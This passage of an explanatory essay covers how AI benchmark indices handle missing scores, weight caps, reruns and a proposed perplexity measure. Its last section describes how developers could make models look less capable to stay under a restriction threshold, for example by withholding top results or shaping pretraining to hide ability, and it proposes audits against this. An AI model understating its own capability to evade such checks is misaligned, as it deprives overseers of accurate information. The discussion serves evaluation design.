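Artificial Analysis runs every benchmark for the Intelligence Index, so scores can be missing only for individual questions within a benchmark. On GDP.pdf, it counts errors and missing attempts as zero. A developer therefore gains nothing when its interface blocks difficult questions, but a technical fault can lower an honest developer's score.

Rules for missing scores matter more for indices that collect scores from elsewhere. Suppose an index weights four benchmarks equally. A model scores 60% on three, and its developer withholds a score of 40% on the fourth.

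| How the index treats the fourth benchmark | Index value |
|---|---|
| An evaluator runs the test and finds the 40% | 55 |
| The missing score counts as zero | 45 |
| The other three benchmarks share its weight | 60 |
| The index fills in a cautious estimate of 50% | 57.5 |

Dividing a missing score's weight among the other scores is simple, but it gives the developer five points. Vyas does this in a personal ranking that combines several indices: when a model has no ECI value, the other three components share the ECI's weight. The rule does little harm there, because developers don't decide whether Epoch publishes an ECI value. It would be a poor choice for scores that developers report themselves.

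Counting a missing score as zero removes the incentive to withhold it, but penalizes developers for gaps they didn't cause, such as a test that no academic group could afford to run. The cautious estimate is a compromise in which the index maker predicts the missing score from the model's other results, then fills in a value near the bottom of the likely range. If predictions have a typical error of eight points, a value ten points below the prediction would be too high for only about one model in ten. A developer then gains by publishing any score above 50%, and gains only 2.5 points instead of five by hiding the 40% score.

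The estimate is better when the index includes related benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. If scores on a benchmark vary across models with a standard deviation of 20 points, a prediction from one benchmark in the same category would have a typical error of about 12 points, and a prediction from one in a different category about 15. These errors are large enough that an index maker should clearly mark estimated scores.

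Requiring a minimum number of scores protects against the worst cases. Epoch AI requires four for the general ECI, but only two in a field for its separate indices of skills such as mathematics. By the formula for leverage, ten extra points on one of two mid-range benchmarks with a slope of 0.08 add 2.5 points to such an index, compared with 1.25 for one of four. The lower minimum lets Epoch include more models but makes each model's index score easier to inflate.

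### Limiting the influence of one benchmark

Fixed weights limit how far a single benchmark can move an index. No benchmark in version 5 of the Intelligence Index counts for more than 15%, but Terminal-Bench-Science counts for that much with only 70 public tasks. Artificial Analysis added Terminal-Bench-Science in the same release that raised the private share to 60%. An index maker worried about memorisation could give small public benchmarks less weight, as Artificial Analysis did when it cut GDP.pdf from 10% to 5%.

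A fitted index needs a different kind of limit. The maker can cap how much a surprising score counts, for example by treating every gap of more than five points between the actual and predicted score as a gap of five. Take a model with mid-range scores on four benchmarks with a slope of 0.08, and inflate one score by 20 points. Under ordinary least squares, all four predicted scores rise by x points until the gaps balance:

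3x = 20 − x

This gives x = 5, or 2.5 ECI points. With the cap, the inflated score can pull with a force of only five:

3x = 5

Now x is 1.7, and the index rises by about 0.8 ECI points. A developer could still inflate every score by a few points, because the cap only reduces large gaps. The cap would also take credit away from a model that really is much better at one kind of task, and ordinary specialisation often produces gaps of more than five points. The cap therefore makes most sense for benchmarks with public questions, where an unusually high score is more suspicious.

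### Testing the released model, and testing it again

Chatbot Arena now requires developers to confirm that the version it tested is the version they release. An index that accepts early access to models needs a similar rule. When version 5 of the Intelligence Index came out, Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Artificial Analysis labelled the model to show this. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can rerun the public tests on them. For a closed model, the evaluator has to buy access as an ordinary customer and repeat part of the test without telling the developer.

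Rerunning a benchmark after a model's release can reveal that the public model differs from the one tested, and it also corrects for luck. Artificial Analysis runs AA-Briefcase once per model and freezes the rating when it adds the model to the index. Freezing keeps the ratings of older models stable as new ones arrive, but a lucky result stays in the index until the benchmark's maker revises it.

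Reruns can reduce inflation, but under Epoch's rule of taking the highest score across settings, more runs could raise a model's value. An evaluator can avoid this by using a first run to choose the best setting and publishing that setting's score from a second run. This removes the effect of luck in the first run but keeps the advantage of a better setting. Running the chosen setting twice doubles its cost, which matters for long agent tests but hardly at all for short question sets.

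### Perplexity as a shared measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure of progress that needs no test questions. In a post published by OpenAI, Pachocki suggested that developers compare how well their models predict text that they have not trained on. For a text of T tokens, the measure is

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. L is the log-perplexity, and e^L is the perplexity. A lower value means better predictions.

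On text from OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce major mathematical results. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, 0.99 means that the model typically assigned the correct token a probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not predict which.

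The measure has two advantages over a benchmark score. It has no fixed set of answers for a developer to train on, provided the text stays private, and it can keep falling after models have solved every question in an older test. Pachocki argues that the measure has tracked the growth of general ability across several generations of models.

Perplexity misses much of what developers do after pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledges. The newsletter thezvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that period because they learned to reason before answering, and an index based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress.

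Comparing different companies' models is also difficult, because the models divide text into different tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well. One divides it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8 nats, and the other into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0 nats. Both have a total loss of 200 nats, but the second model looks worse per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead gives both about 0.29 bits per byte.

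Microsoft avoided the problem because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's private text. It reported 0.819 for the base version of its MAI-2 model, close to the score of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Other developers would need a common text held by a neutral body. OpenAI's internal code is a poor candidate because a company's models may be unusually good at predicting its own programming style.

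Developers could also game perplexity by adding text that resembles the test to their training data, which would lower their figure. This is the same problem as training on the test task.

### When a high score brings restrictions

Pachocki wants to use perplexity to set a limit on models as well as to compare them. Developers would agree not to go beyond the limit until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. This would reverse the incentive behind most gaming, because developers would benefit from looking less capable.

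A private test offers little protection against this, because a developer needs to know the answers to inflate a score but not to lower one. A developer could leave computer code out of pretraining, or stop pretraining early and rely more on reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. To detect either method, an auditor would need access to the finished model and its training records, and would have to check whether the model's abilities match those expected from its perplexity.

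The rules for missing scores would also have to change if an index such as the ECI determined which models faced restrictions. Developers would then withhold their best results instead of their worst, so a cautious estimate would have to come from the top of the likely range. A minimum of four scores would let a developer escape the restrictions by preventing outsiders from completing a fourth test. Epoch's highest-score rule would be more useful for setting restrictions than for ranking models, because a developer could not lower its model's value by adding weak runs.
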